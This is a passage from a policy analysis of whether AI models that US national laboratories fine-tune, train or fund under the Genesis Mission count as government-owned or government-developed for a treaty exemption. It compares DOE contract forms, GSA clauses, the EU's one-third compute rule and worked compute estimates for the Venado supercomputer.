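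Governments can also control models they have never bought. AP reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic complied by disabling them for all its customers. For a time the government had in effect shut off a private company's product worldwide, which is more power than the Pentagon ever had over Claude under its contract. Nobody would call Fable 5 a government model, though, because the government was acting as a regulator, as it does when it grounds an airliner. Any test based on control would have to exclude regulatory power.

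## The Genesis Mission and the ownership of what it produces

OpenAI's model on Venado and the nuclear classifier each came from one company working with a fairly small group of government experts. The Genesis Mission involves 16 national laboratories, more than 150 companies and hundreds of research teams, many of which will train or adapt models jointly. This makes it a good test of whether funding or ownership can determine whose a model is. Funding gives no stable answer, because federal cash, company cash and company credits all go into the same projects. Ownership works better, but the result depends on the type of contract, and the government usually gets a licence instead of ownership when a company takes part.

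### What the executive order requires

President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 through Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register four days later as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to use the government's scientific data to train *scientific foundation models*, which researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field, and to build agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

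The Secretary of Energy must "establish and operate" the infrastructure for the Genesis Mission, called the American Science and Security Platform. It is supposed to combine supercomputers, cloud services, datasets, models and robotic laboratories. Suppose a chemist wants a better liquid for batteries. An AI agent on the Platform could search old DOE measurements, use a chemistry model to propose 50 candidates, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best three to a robotic laboratory for testing. The agent might rely on a company's model in a commercial cloud, while the chemistry model might come from a university and the supercomputer from the government. Knowing that the Platform is a government system is therefore little help in working out who owns each model on it.

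The order leaves the Secretary to set the rules on who owns the mission's results. He must establish "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of the intellectual property that the mission produces, including discoveries from experiments that an AI directs. He must also develop standard agreements for partnerships, data use and model sharing, for which the order names CRADAs and user-facility partnerships as possible forms. The inclusion of trade secrets and commercialisation suggests that the drafters did not expect the government to keep all the intellectual property.

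These instructions bind the Department of Energy (DOE), but only as far as existing law and the funding Congress provides allow. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that disliked DOE's ownership policy could not sue under the order, and another country could not cite it as proof that the government owned a particular model.

### From memorandums to awards

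The December 2025 memorandums were statements of interest. The Department of Energy (DOE) described the 24 signatories as "interested in collaborating". Some already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a public request for information. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership but wrote that it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers, and that it "aspires" to expand its existing arrangements with DOE. DOE would probably have had no legal claim if Anthropic had never sent the engineers.

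The consortium that followed in February 2026 mainly brings its members together. By November it had about 70 members (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The Department of Energy described it as a single access point for members and their resources, with working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics. RTI International, the research institute that runs it through a hub called TechWerx, says members will collaborate under "future project agreements". Joining therefore probably does not determine who owns a model that two members later build together.

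The Department of Energy funded the programme through a call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), which opened on 17 March. It offered $293 million in total, for small teams in a first phase and large teams in a second. According to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, a large team could win between $6 million and $15 million over three years and had to include a national laboratory and an industry partner. The department encouraged small teams to include a company too but did not require it.

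DOE chose 278 Genesis Mission projects in July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). But companies were the largest group among the 342 participating institutions, with 157 compared with 142 universities. DOE warned that selection did not guarantee funding and that it could cancel negotiations with any team for any reason. In October, DOE added 12 large-team awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six small ones.

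The 12 large projects will produce very different results. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes a team led by the University of California San Diego that plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger and train models on it. Another team, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is developing a shared AI platform to run particle accelerators at several laboratories. A third, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will simulate the company's own fusion machine. An exemption for "the Genesis Mission's models" would cover all three projects, although the government's role differs greatly among them.

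DOE planned to fund the winning teams through "other transaction" agreements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). These contracts fall outside the usual rules for government purchases and grants. They are binding once both sides have signed, but in one of the two standard versions, either side can withdraw without giving a reason after 30 days' notice. In the other, DOE pays only when a team has completed a milestone.

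### Cash, credits and the funding test

In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, not cash. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 71% of the total. By late November, Wilkinson put industry's contribution at $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens (the pieces of text by which AI companies charge) and other help.

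This is more than eight times the $293 million that DOE offered in its call, but the two sums are not comparable, because DOE's money can pay a chemist's salary, while a credit only lets someone use a company's product up to a stated price, which the company sets. It is also unclear how firmly the companies are committed. A pledge may become binding when a company signs an agreement with a particular team, but unused credits might expire.

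Companies on the winning teams have a more definite duty to contribute. They must bear at least 20% of the cost of basic and applied research, and 50% of the cost of demonstrating a technology or applying it commercially. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) allow contributions in kind as well as in cash.

Suppose DOE contributes $8 million to a research project, and a company contributes $2 million plus computing credits with a list price of $20 million. If the credits count at list price, the public share is 8/30, or 27%. If they count at what it costs the company to provide them, say $5 million, the public share is 8/15, or 53%. Whether an exemption for models with mostly public funding applied would then depend on how an accountant valued the credits, and outsiders would have trouble checking the company's costs. Neither figure includes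 the company's spending on the original model, which could be far larger than the cost of the whole project.

The source of some of the public money is also in dispute. Press reports claimed that the office of Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed those reports in a November interview with Zhang, which also covered concerns about the rest of DOE's science budget. A few days later he told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had been pressing Congress for more. A funding shortage gives the mission a motive to draw on existing budgets, but does not show that it did so. The dispute matters to scientists who might lose grants, but it has little bearing on the funding test, because money that DOE moves between research programmes is public either way.

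Congress could still change the balance. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee has instead proposed capping funding for Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $468 million. The department's temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Around 15 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion to the mission, but those commitments also depend on what Congress provides.

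### Ownership under the ordinary contract forms

A laboratory can work on a model under several kinds of contract, which allocate rights to the results differently. Work that a laboratory does by itself for DOE falls under its operating contract, which generally includes a data-rights clause from DOE's purchasing regulations, DEAR 970.5227-2. Under this clause, the government owns the technical data and software that the contractor first produces under the contract. The clause does not mention model weights, but they probably count as either technical data or software.

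If that is right, the government owns the weights of a model that a contractor's scientists train for DOE from scratch, which would be enough to exempt the model under the sample clause. But the contractor may ask DOE for permission to claim copyright, as laboratories often do when they want to license software to companies. If DOE agrees, the contractor holds the copyright and the government keeps a broad licence to copy and modify the work. The model could therefore lose its exemption because of a routine request to DOE's patent lawyers.

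If the laboratory instead fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own, the government can own only what the laboratory added. The original developer's licence still applies to the rest.

A laboratory and a company usually sign a *CRADA* when both contribute to the research. Under the federal statute on CRADAs, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the laboratory may provide staff, equipment and data, but it may not give the company money. The statute deals mostly with inventions. It gives the company the option of an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory employees make in the project, and the government also keeps a licence. The parties may keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. A new training method might be a patentable invention, but a file of weights is more like software or data, so its ownership depends mainly on the parties' agreement.

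*Strategic partnership projects*, in which an outside sponsor pays a laboratory for work, are closer to ordinary commercial research. A chip company that pays a laboratory the full cost of fine-tuning the company's model can usually own the results and keep them secret. The government may keep a limited licence or none, depending on the terms. The company would still own the model even if government employees or contractors did all the training on a government machine.

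The fourth form, a *user-facility agreement*, lets outsiders use a laboratory's equipment for their own work. For example, a company's engineers might train their model on a DOE supercomputer for a month. If they agree to publish their findings, they usually pay little or nothing for access, and the government gets wide rights to use the data they produce. The government gets much narrower rights if they pay the full cost and keep the results private. In both cases the company would normally own its weights.

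### What the Genesis agreements add

The agreements for Genesis teams are more useful for this question than the older forms because DOE wrote them with AI models in mind. They define an "AI Artifact" to include a model's weights, code, data and outputs. The versions DOE published in July 2026 are samples, and teams negotiate the details, so the signed agreements may differ.

Under the samples, a university or company that wins an award may claim copyright in what it produces, including weights. The government's rights depend on which of two sets of data terms the agreement contains:

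- **Open terms** give the government "unlimited rights" in everything the team delivers. It can use, change and publish the weights, and let anyone else do the same.
- **Proprietary terms** let the team mark its new data and models as protected for an agreed number of years. The government may use them and show them to the laboratories in confidence, but may not publish them until the period ends. After that it has unlimited rights.

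Even unlimited rights give the government less than ownership, because it cannot stop the university or company from using the same weights or selling access to them.

A team must deliver its model in a form that DOE can offer to scientists through the American Science Cloud, a shared research system. It must also certify that it has sufficient rights to every component, including any model someone else trained. A university that fine-tuned a company's model would therefore need the company's agreement before it could deliver the result and collect its payment.

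Another sample agreement covers teams that include a laboratory. DOE calls it a "bridge agreement" and bases it on the CRADA statute. DOE funds the laboratory and its partner separately, so no money passes between them. Each side's contract with DOE, which for a laboratory is its operating contract, governs what that side produces.

An attached data-use agreement gives the parties three choices for the weights of a fine-tuned model:

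- **The developer owns them**, subject to the licence conditions of the original model.
- **The parties own them jointly**, subject to any licence they need for the original.
- **The parties split the model.** The laboratory owns the architecture and the training code, and the company owns the weights for the specific task.

None of these choices names the government as owner, but it receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to copy, modify and distribute the copyrightable results, subject to the confidentiality period. The government may still come to own the laboratory's share through the operating contract, a separate document that the company has not signed.

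The wording also weakens the argument that a laboratory is the government. The agreements define "Government" as the federal government, including its agencies and departments, and treat the laboratory's contractor as a separate party. One term prohibits sharing certain artifacts "outside the Government" for two years, with an exception for "support contractors and laboratory operators". Laboratory operators would not need this exception if they were already inside the government. DOE wrote the wording for a funding programme, not a treaty, but another country could fairly quote it back to the United States.

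In practice, some teams will not own anything exclusively. A simpler version of the bridge agreement requires the parties to claim copyright in the weights and then release them under an open-source licence. DOE also launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, according to its programme web page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). If a laboratory held the copyright in an openly licensed model, and a treaty counted the laboratory as the government, the sample clause would exempt a model that anyone could download and run.

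#### Control without ownership

DOE keeps considerable control over who may see a model it does not own. Under the sample terms for confidential work, a team may never give non-public data to organisations owned or controlled by certain countries, including China and Russia, without DOE's written approval. For two years after the project ends, the same restriction applies to all foreign governments and foreign-controlled companies. The terms define data broadly enough to include model weights.

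This would matter if an AI agreement allowed international inspections. A company that had fine-tuned its model with Genesis funding could not show the unpublished weights to a French inspector during those two years without DOE's permission. The United States could give that permission, and presumably would have to if it had accepted the inspections. Until it did, the company could not comply with both its contract and the treaty, even though it owned the model and the model was not exempt.

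DOE does not expect the funded projects to involve classified information, but the agreements also let it review their results at any time. If it decides that something requires classification, the team has to send the material to DOE. The government could therefore become the only lawful holder of a university's model without having bought it. Such cases will probably be rare, because the parties to a data-use agreement may not exchange classified data without written authorisation.

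### The General Services Administration's clause

The government claims much more when it buys AI as an ordinary customer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for federal agencies, drafted a clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It covers "custom development", which includes fine-tuning for the government under a contract.

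Under this draft, the government would own a fine-tuned model, including its weights, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains. The company would have only a limited licence to use the model during the contract, which the government could revoke. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* adds that the company would keep its original model but could not use or benefit from the custom version without written permission.

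Companies objected to parts of the draft, and GSA published a milder version in June. The new version dropped a demand for a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Anthropic had refused a similar demand from the Pentagon. The June version also protected data that a company had before the contract. But it kept government ownership of custom developments, according to a summary by PubKGroup.

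GSA issued the clause at the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It set 19 October as the effective date and made some further changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The drafts are therefore good evidence of what GSA wanted, but weaker evidence of what a company selling a custom model must now accept.

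A Genesis award is expressly not a purchase, so GSA's clause would not normally apply to it. If an agency hires a company to fine-tune its model on government data, the agency would own the new weights under GSA's drafts, and the sample clause would exempt them. But if the company does the same training as a member of a Genesis team, it will probably keep the weights or share them with a laboratory.

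The next table compares the forms. It assumes that someone has fine-tuned a company's existing model, and that the company still owns the original.

| Contract form | Probable owner of the fine-tuned weights | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operating contract, with the laboratory working alone | The government owns the laboratory's changes, unless DOE lets the contractor claim copyright | Ownership of the changes, or a broad licence |
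| CRADA | Whoever the agreement names | Usually a broad licence, after a confidentiality period |
| Work that a company pays a laboratory to do | Usually the company | A limited licence or none |
| User-facility agreement | Usually the company | Wide rights if the company publishes, few if it pays the full cost |
| Genesis award without a laboratory | The university or company that did the work | Unlimited rights, at once or after some years |
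| Genesis bridge agreement with a laboratory | The developer, both parties, or the company | A permanent licence, after a confidentiality period |
| GSA purchase, under the drafts of 2026 | The government | Ownership |

### A worked example: fine-tuning under a CRADA

Suppose a company owns the corrosion model with the weights 0.2 for temperature and 0.1 for humidity. A national laboratory has DOE's unclassified measurements of an alloy that damp air damages badly. The two sign a CRADA on the Genesis terms and continue training the model on the laboratory's computer. The humidity weight rises to 0.16, and the temperature weight stays at 0.2.

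Before the project starts, each side lists what it already has. The company lists its two original sets of weights, and the laboratory lists the measurements. Each then lets the other use what it listed, but only for the project. Training on the measurements does not make DOE an owner of the weights.

Ownership of the new weights depends on which of the three terms the parties choose and, in one case, on who does the training:

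| Term in the agreement | Who owns 0.2 and 0.16? | Exempt as "owned by the government"? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the weights, and laboratory staff did all the training | The laboratory's contractor, or the government through the operating contract | Possibly |
| The developer owns the weights, and both sides did the training | Probably both | Unclear |
| Joint ownership | Both | Unclear |
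| Split, with weights going to the company | The company | No |

In the first row, the company could argue that the laboratory owns only its change to the model, since the weight of 0.2 has not changed. Some rows are marked "unclear" because the sample clause does not mention part-ownership. Even if half a model is enough for the exemption, the government, not the contractor, must own the laboratory's half.

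The government gets its licence in every row. DOE could run the new model, change it, and eventually publish it. But the company permits use of its original weights only until the project ends, and the sample terms prohibit "ongoing use" of them without a separate licence. Since the new file still contains the 0.2, the government could hold a permanent licence to the new weights but still need the company's consent to keep using them. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance that DOE may deploy the finished model, and many will do so because of the certification for the American Science Cloud.

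Engineers often store such an adaptation as a separate file containing only the changes. Here the file would hold 0 for temperature and 0.06 for humidity. The laboratory could own that file outright without any dispute over the original. But at 20 degrees and 50% humidity, the changes alone give an estimate of 3. The right answer is 12, and the company's model supplies the other 9. If the sample clause exempted the file of changes, it would exempt something useless by itself, and the agreement would still cover the model that makes it work.

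For a frontier model the imbalance would usually be greater. The company's original weights would contain nearly all of the model's information about language, mathematics and programming. The laboratory's changes would add information about one alloy, but they might still be the only part worth hiding from another country.

The company may also be free to sell the finished model. One of the sample deployment terms lets the company offer it to anyone in the United States, while DOE and the laboratory promise not to share unpublished parts of it outside the government for two years. With joint ownership, this term could produce a commercial product that the sample clause arguably exempts. Both parties might prefer that outcome and could achieve it by choosing a different term in a standard form, without changing the model itself.

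Drafters could prevent this by exempting only models to which a government has exclusive rights. A custom model under GSA's drafts would probably qualify, because the company could not use it without permission. A laboratory's own model would qualify if the government had kept the rights and had not published the weights. The jointly owned corrosion model would not qualify, even if it was built from secret measurements.

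## How much training makes a laboratory the developer

The sample clause exempts models that a government "developed", whoever owns them. Even if a contractor-run laboratory counts as part of the government, it is unclear how much of a model's training the laboratory would have to do to count as its developer. Most of what laboratories do with AI lies between asking an existing model such as o3 a question, which is not development, and training a model from random numbers, which clearly is. The European Union has a rule for such cases that draws the line by counting arithmetic operations.

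### From prompts to training from scratch

It helps to attach numbers to one imaginary company model. Suppose it has 1 trillion weights, and the company trained it on 83 trillion tokens of text. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple estimate of training compute, the number of operations that training takes:

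operations = 6 × weights × tokens

The company therefore used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Prompting and document retrieval do not change the model's weights. A prompt might tell the model to answer as a metallurgist and to give temperatures in kelvin. Retrieval is a more elaborate form of prompting. In the Livermore system that Westlund describes, software extracts the text of a project's documents, cuts it into passages and stores them in a searchable form. When somebody asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. A laboratory could load a million secret reports this way without doing any training, and deleting them would leave the company's model exactly as it was on delivery.

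A laboratory that writes search software around a company's model has built a system without changing the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that successive OECD definitions have blurred the line between models and systems. Many AI rules borrow their definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. If a treaty copied one of these definitions, a government might claim to have developed a model because its laboratory wrote the search software.

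Fine-tuning changes the weights, usually by small amounts. A few thousand examples can be enough. If the laboratory instead used 1 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each, the training would take 6 × 10^21 operations, about 0.001% of what the company used. The laboratory can store its changes in a separate file, as in the corrosion example, and removing that file restores the original model.

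Long further training uses far more material. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has been collecting text for its own AI project, and *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) gives a figure of about 100 million scientific papers. At 10,000 tokens each, those papers would total 1 trillion tokens. Training the company's model on all of them would take 6 × 10^24 operations, or 1.2% of the original compute, and would change nearly every weight. Someone with both versions could still subtract one from the other, but the differences could fill a file as large as the model.

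A laboratory can also train a new model on another model's outputs, a method called *distillation*. Suppose the company's model generates 1 trillion tokens of worked answers, and the laboratory trains a small model with 10 billion weights on them. The training takes 6 × 10^22 operations. The new file contains none of the company's weights, yet most of what the small model can do came from the large one. The dependence can be complete, since a laboratory could collect a few of the corrosion model's estimates, fit a new formula to them and arrive at 0.2 and 0.1 again without opening the company's file. Companies' terms often forbid customers to train competing models this way, so the laboratory might need permission.

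A laboratory that trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, so every weight in the finished model comes from its own run rather than from an earlier model. It still relies on text that other people wrote and methods they published. To match the company's model by the same method, the laboratory would need the full 5 × 10^26 operations and 83 trillion tokens.

### The European one-third rule

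The EU's AI Act requires the *provider* of a general-purpose model to, among other things, document how the model works and summarise its training data. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. This can be a company or a "public authority, agency or other body". Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes a provider.

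According to the European Commission, an organization that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). Such differences are hard to measure, so the Commission adds an indicative criterion, which is that the modifier's training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

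The limit is a fraction because training on the same data takes more operations in a larger model. A fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. Both runs use the same number of weights, so a third of the compute means a third of the tokens. The imaginary laboratory would need about 28 trillion tokens, or 28 times the text in Argonne's 100 million papers, and would probably run out of useful text long before that.

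Reinforcement learning could get around the shortage of documents. The model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards its successes, so the model produces much of its own training material. A laboratory with few documents about alloys could still use enormous amounts of compute to reward a model for alloy designs that do well in a simulation.

Those who modify a model often don't know how much compute its original training took, because companies tend to keep the figure secret. If they can't estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed number. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

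The guidelines also cover who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service. Control of the weights is an important factor. If Livermore's scientists fine-tuned a model that stayed in the company's cloud, the company might therefore count as the modifier, but for a model fine-tuned on Venado, it would more likely be the laboratory.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risk and reduce it. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update the documentation when a modification falls below the threshold for becoming a provider, and infers that the original provider probably must. A treaty with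 the same gap could make OpenAI responsible for an adapted model on a classified network that OpenAI cannot inspect.

The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. An EU regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of the regulation's main changes, lists no change to this threshold. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a newer document from the Commission's AI Office discusses how duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

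The rule would not apply directly to secret work on Venado, since the Act exempts national security and the laboratory would not be selling the model in Europe. But it is an official attempt to set a numerical threshold, which the sample clause lacks, so treaty drafters might well borrow it.

### How long it would take on Venado

The calculation starts from Venado's 2,560 Grace Hopper chips. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100, an NVIDIA chip of the same Hopper generation, at 989 trillion operations a second, so 10^15 is a fair round figure for each chip. Training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assume that they reach 40% of it and that the laboratory uses the whole machine for nothing else:

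2,560 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.02 × 10^18 operations a second

A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so Venado could perform about 2.65 × 10^24 operations in that time.

A third of the imaginary company's 5 × 10^26 operations is 1.67 × 10^26. Venado would need more than five years to perform that many, and by then both the machine and the model would probably be obsolete. On 100,000 newer chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the same training would take 19 days at 40% utilisation. The laboratories may soon have such hardware. Argonne is developing two more AI machines, Solstice and Equinox, with NVIDIA and Oracle, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility.

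The result is very different with the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which Venado would reach in about 38 days. The table compares three ways to adapt the imaginary model on Venado.

| Training on Venado | Operations | Time | Over a third of the original? | Over the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | 1.6 hours | No | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | 68 days | No | Yes |
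| 28 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5.2 years | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the laboratory becomes the provider only if it doesn't know how much compute the company used. It could not calculate that figure from the weights alone, because the formula also requires the number of training tokens. The company could resolve this by disclosing one number, but it might have reasons not to.

In Europe, crossing the threshold brings duties, so a modifier has a reason to ask the company for the figure and to keep its own estimate low. Under the sample clause, crossing it would bring an exemption, so a laboratory would have a reason not to ask and to estimate its own compute high. The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate compute as long as they believe the result is within 30%. That tolerance is sensible for a company's own paperwork, but it would be risky in a treaty whose parties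 distrust each other.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead sets a fixed cap of 10^23 operations on further training, which Venado would reach in a little over a day. The cap is meant to limit how capable models become, while the European fraction determines who is responsible for them. Copying the fraction into an exemption would use it for neither purpose.

### What a compute rule misses

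Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes the company's model on 10 million tokens of secret reports about weapon design. That takes 6 × 10^19 operations, or about a minute on Venado after setup. If the reports contain the few facts that the model lacked, the fine-tuned model might be able to help design a weapon when the original could not. Under the one-third rule, the company would still be the developer, so the model would not be exempt as government-developed, even though it would be one of the things the government would least want a foreign inspector to see.

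Lowering the threshold would not fix this. If a minute of training were enough to make a laboratory the developer, a company could have one fine-tune each of its models on a few documents about alloys and then argue that the government had developed them all.

The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops. Its underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, so it could in principle treat the weapons model as new. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the exceptional cases as "specifically" those above one third, which leaves less room to count a small but dangerous change.

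Whole models can fall below compute thresholds in the same way. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. Specialised scientific models like ESM3 are the kind the laboratories are best placed to build, so a rule based on compute would tend to underrate their work.

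A compute threshold would also overrate some training. A laboratory could train a model on the same documents again and again until it passed the threshold, with little benefit. For a distilled model, the Commission does not count the compute that trained the parent model, although for models with systemic risk it does count the compute spent on writing unpublished training texts. The imaginary laboratory could generate texts for roughly three weeks, train its small distilled model on them in about 16 hours on Venado, and then say that it had trained every weight itself, even though the model might contain no government knowledge. If it instead spent 68 days adapting the company's own weights using 100 million papers, it would not count as the developer under the one-third rule.

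Retrieval needs no training compute. A model that can search a million secret reports may be more useful to a weapons designer than one a laboratory has fine-tuned on a few of them. Drafters who want to protect secrets might do better to exempt the document collection from inspection and keep the model under the agreement.

A more direct approach is to give the original model and the laboratory's version the same questions about, say, uranium enrichment. If the original got 20% right and the laboratory's version got 80%, the laboratory would have a good claim to have developed that ability. But a convincing test of weapons knowledge would be secret, so other states would have to trust the scores.

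Another test, which the AI Act already applies to high-risk systems, is whether the original provider expected the change. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and that retraining counts as substantial only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. A company that sells a general assistant has presumably not planned for secret weapons training, so the laboratory would become responsible even after a very short training run. A company could weaken this test by writing a plan that covered every conceivable use.

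*One Checkpoint* also considers what an auditor would need to check a claim about how often a fine-tuned model fails. Results from one version of a model do not reliably hold for the next, so the auditor has to rerun the training, which requires the method and the data. For the training methods in the paper, a full audit takes only minutes to hours of compute, and getting access is harder. At a weapons laboratory, the government would want to keep that data from the auditor.

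### Models the laboratories have trained

AuroraGPT is probably the clearest example of a language model that a national laboratory trained from scratch. Argonne named it after Aurora, the Intel-based supercomputer that did much of the computing. Early coverage, such as TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, described a model with 1 trillion weights. Argonne's researchers have since presented far smaller models. *AuroraGPT: Training Foundation Models on Supercomputers* reports training one with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens and another with 2 billion weights on 7 trillion tokens.

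The formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 operations for each. That is just below the 10^23 threshold at which the Commission would normally treat a language model as general-purpose, and about 1/6,000 of the operations for the hypothetical company model. Venado could train either in under a day.

The training material includes scientific papers and a public collection of web pages, books and other general text. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) also lists news, history and law. The team worked on turning raw data, such as entries in a chemistry database, into written descriptions, because a language model needs text to learn from. The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to compare methods for the later stages of training.

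AuroraGPT began as what Thakur calls an internal project, funded with money that a laboratory can spend on research of its own choosing, so Argonne's scientists seem to have had more say in it than officials in Washington. In September 2025 the laboratory was running four fine-tuned versions on a service for its own staff and the users of its computing facility. The service offered about 30 models in all, most of them from companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Alibaba. If Argonne counts as the government, AuroraGPT is one of the easiest models to exempt, but few foreign inspectors would care about a model of this size.

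Argonne also leads the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which supports teams building scientific models across the laboratories. Congress prompted it with a 2025 statute, Public Law 119-21. The law calls for a public-private consortium to prepare the Department of Energy's data and use it to develop "self-improving" models, according to eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*. The department announced $30 million for ModCon. ModCon's *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* lists 12 laboratories with leading, major or supporting roles, working "in coordination with" the weapons laboratories.

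ModCon mostly provides shared services, such as preparing data, evaluating models and arranging intellectual property agreements with partners. The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026), a presentation from May, shows 16 early model teams but no finished model. Their subjects include fusion, the power grid, nuclear reactors and particle accelerators. The accelerator team and another that designs chips for extreme conditions won large Genesis awards in October. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* describes a foundation model project at a weapons laboratory, called Agent Bayes. It is too early to tell how many of these funded projects will produce models that anyone uses.

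The Genesis Mission plans both to adapt existing models and to train new ones from scratch. A fact sheet from the Department of Energy describes AI agents built on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", along with specialised models that teams are adapting or training on the department's simulations and experiments. A fusion scientist might ask a company's model a question, and that model would use a laboratory's model to predict how a plasma behaves. The laboratory could be the developer of the second model without having any claim to the first, a difference that would be lost if the two were counted as one model.

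The Department of Energy's most ambitious release so far, Genesis-Science-1, is still at the planning stage or in development. It is to be an open-weight model for scientific research and the first model from the Genesis Open Models Initiative. The department announced in August 2026 that it was developing the model with Arcee, an American company that makes open-weight models, and FedScoop reported that month that work was still under way. The department says the release will include the weights and a technical report.

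Arcee AI and the laboratories have divided the work unevenly. Arcee AI writes in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it has secured the computing power, will do every stage of training and will prepare the model for release. Laboratory scientists and engineers will supply scientific material that they have reviewed, according to the company's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. Gil, the mission's director, calls the result "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories".

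Arcee is the developer if the test is training compute, because supplying data takes no training operations. Under the EU's definition, the Department of Energy could be the provider without doing any training, if it is having Arcee develop the model and releases it commercially under the department's own name. If the two release it as a joint effort, the guidelines suggest that the coordinator would usually be the provider, but leave this to be decided case by case. The sample clause uses only the word "developed", so the United States could cite the laboratories' data and the department's leadership of the programme, while another country could point out that a private company did all the training.

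## Arguments for and against exempting laboratory models

The models that laboratories run, adapt or build differ too much for one argument to cover them all. The arguments are easier to weigh once it is clear how far each kind of model belongs to the government.

### Six models and five tests

In the table, the models on classified machines are assumed to do weapons research. The consortium model follows the plan for Genesis-Science-1, so anyone can download it. The last row covers only the copy that a company runs for its own business.

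| Model | Operator | Funding | Ownership | Control | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, unchanged, on a classified machine | Disputed | No | Probably no | Disputed | Yes |
| The same model, fine-tuned on secret data | Disputed | Mostly no | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Jointly built safety classifier in a commercial product | No | Disputed | Probably no | No | Disputed |
| Model built by a public-private consortium | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed |
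| Model trained from scratch by a laboratory | Disputed | Yes | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| That model, licensed to a company | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Three cells under *operator* are disputed because a contractor's staff would run the model. If an agreement counted contractors as part of the government, all three would become "Yes".

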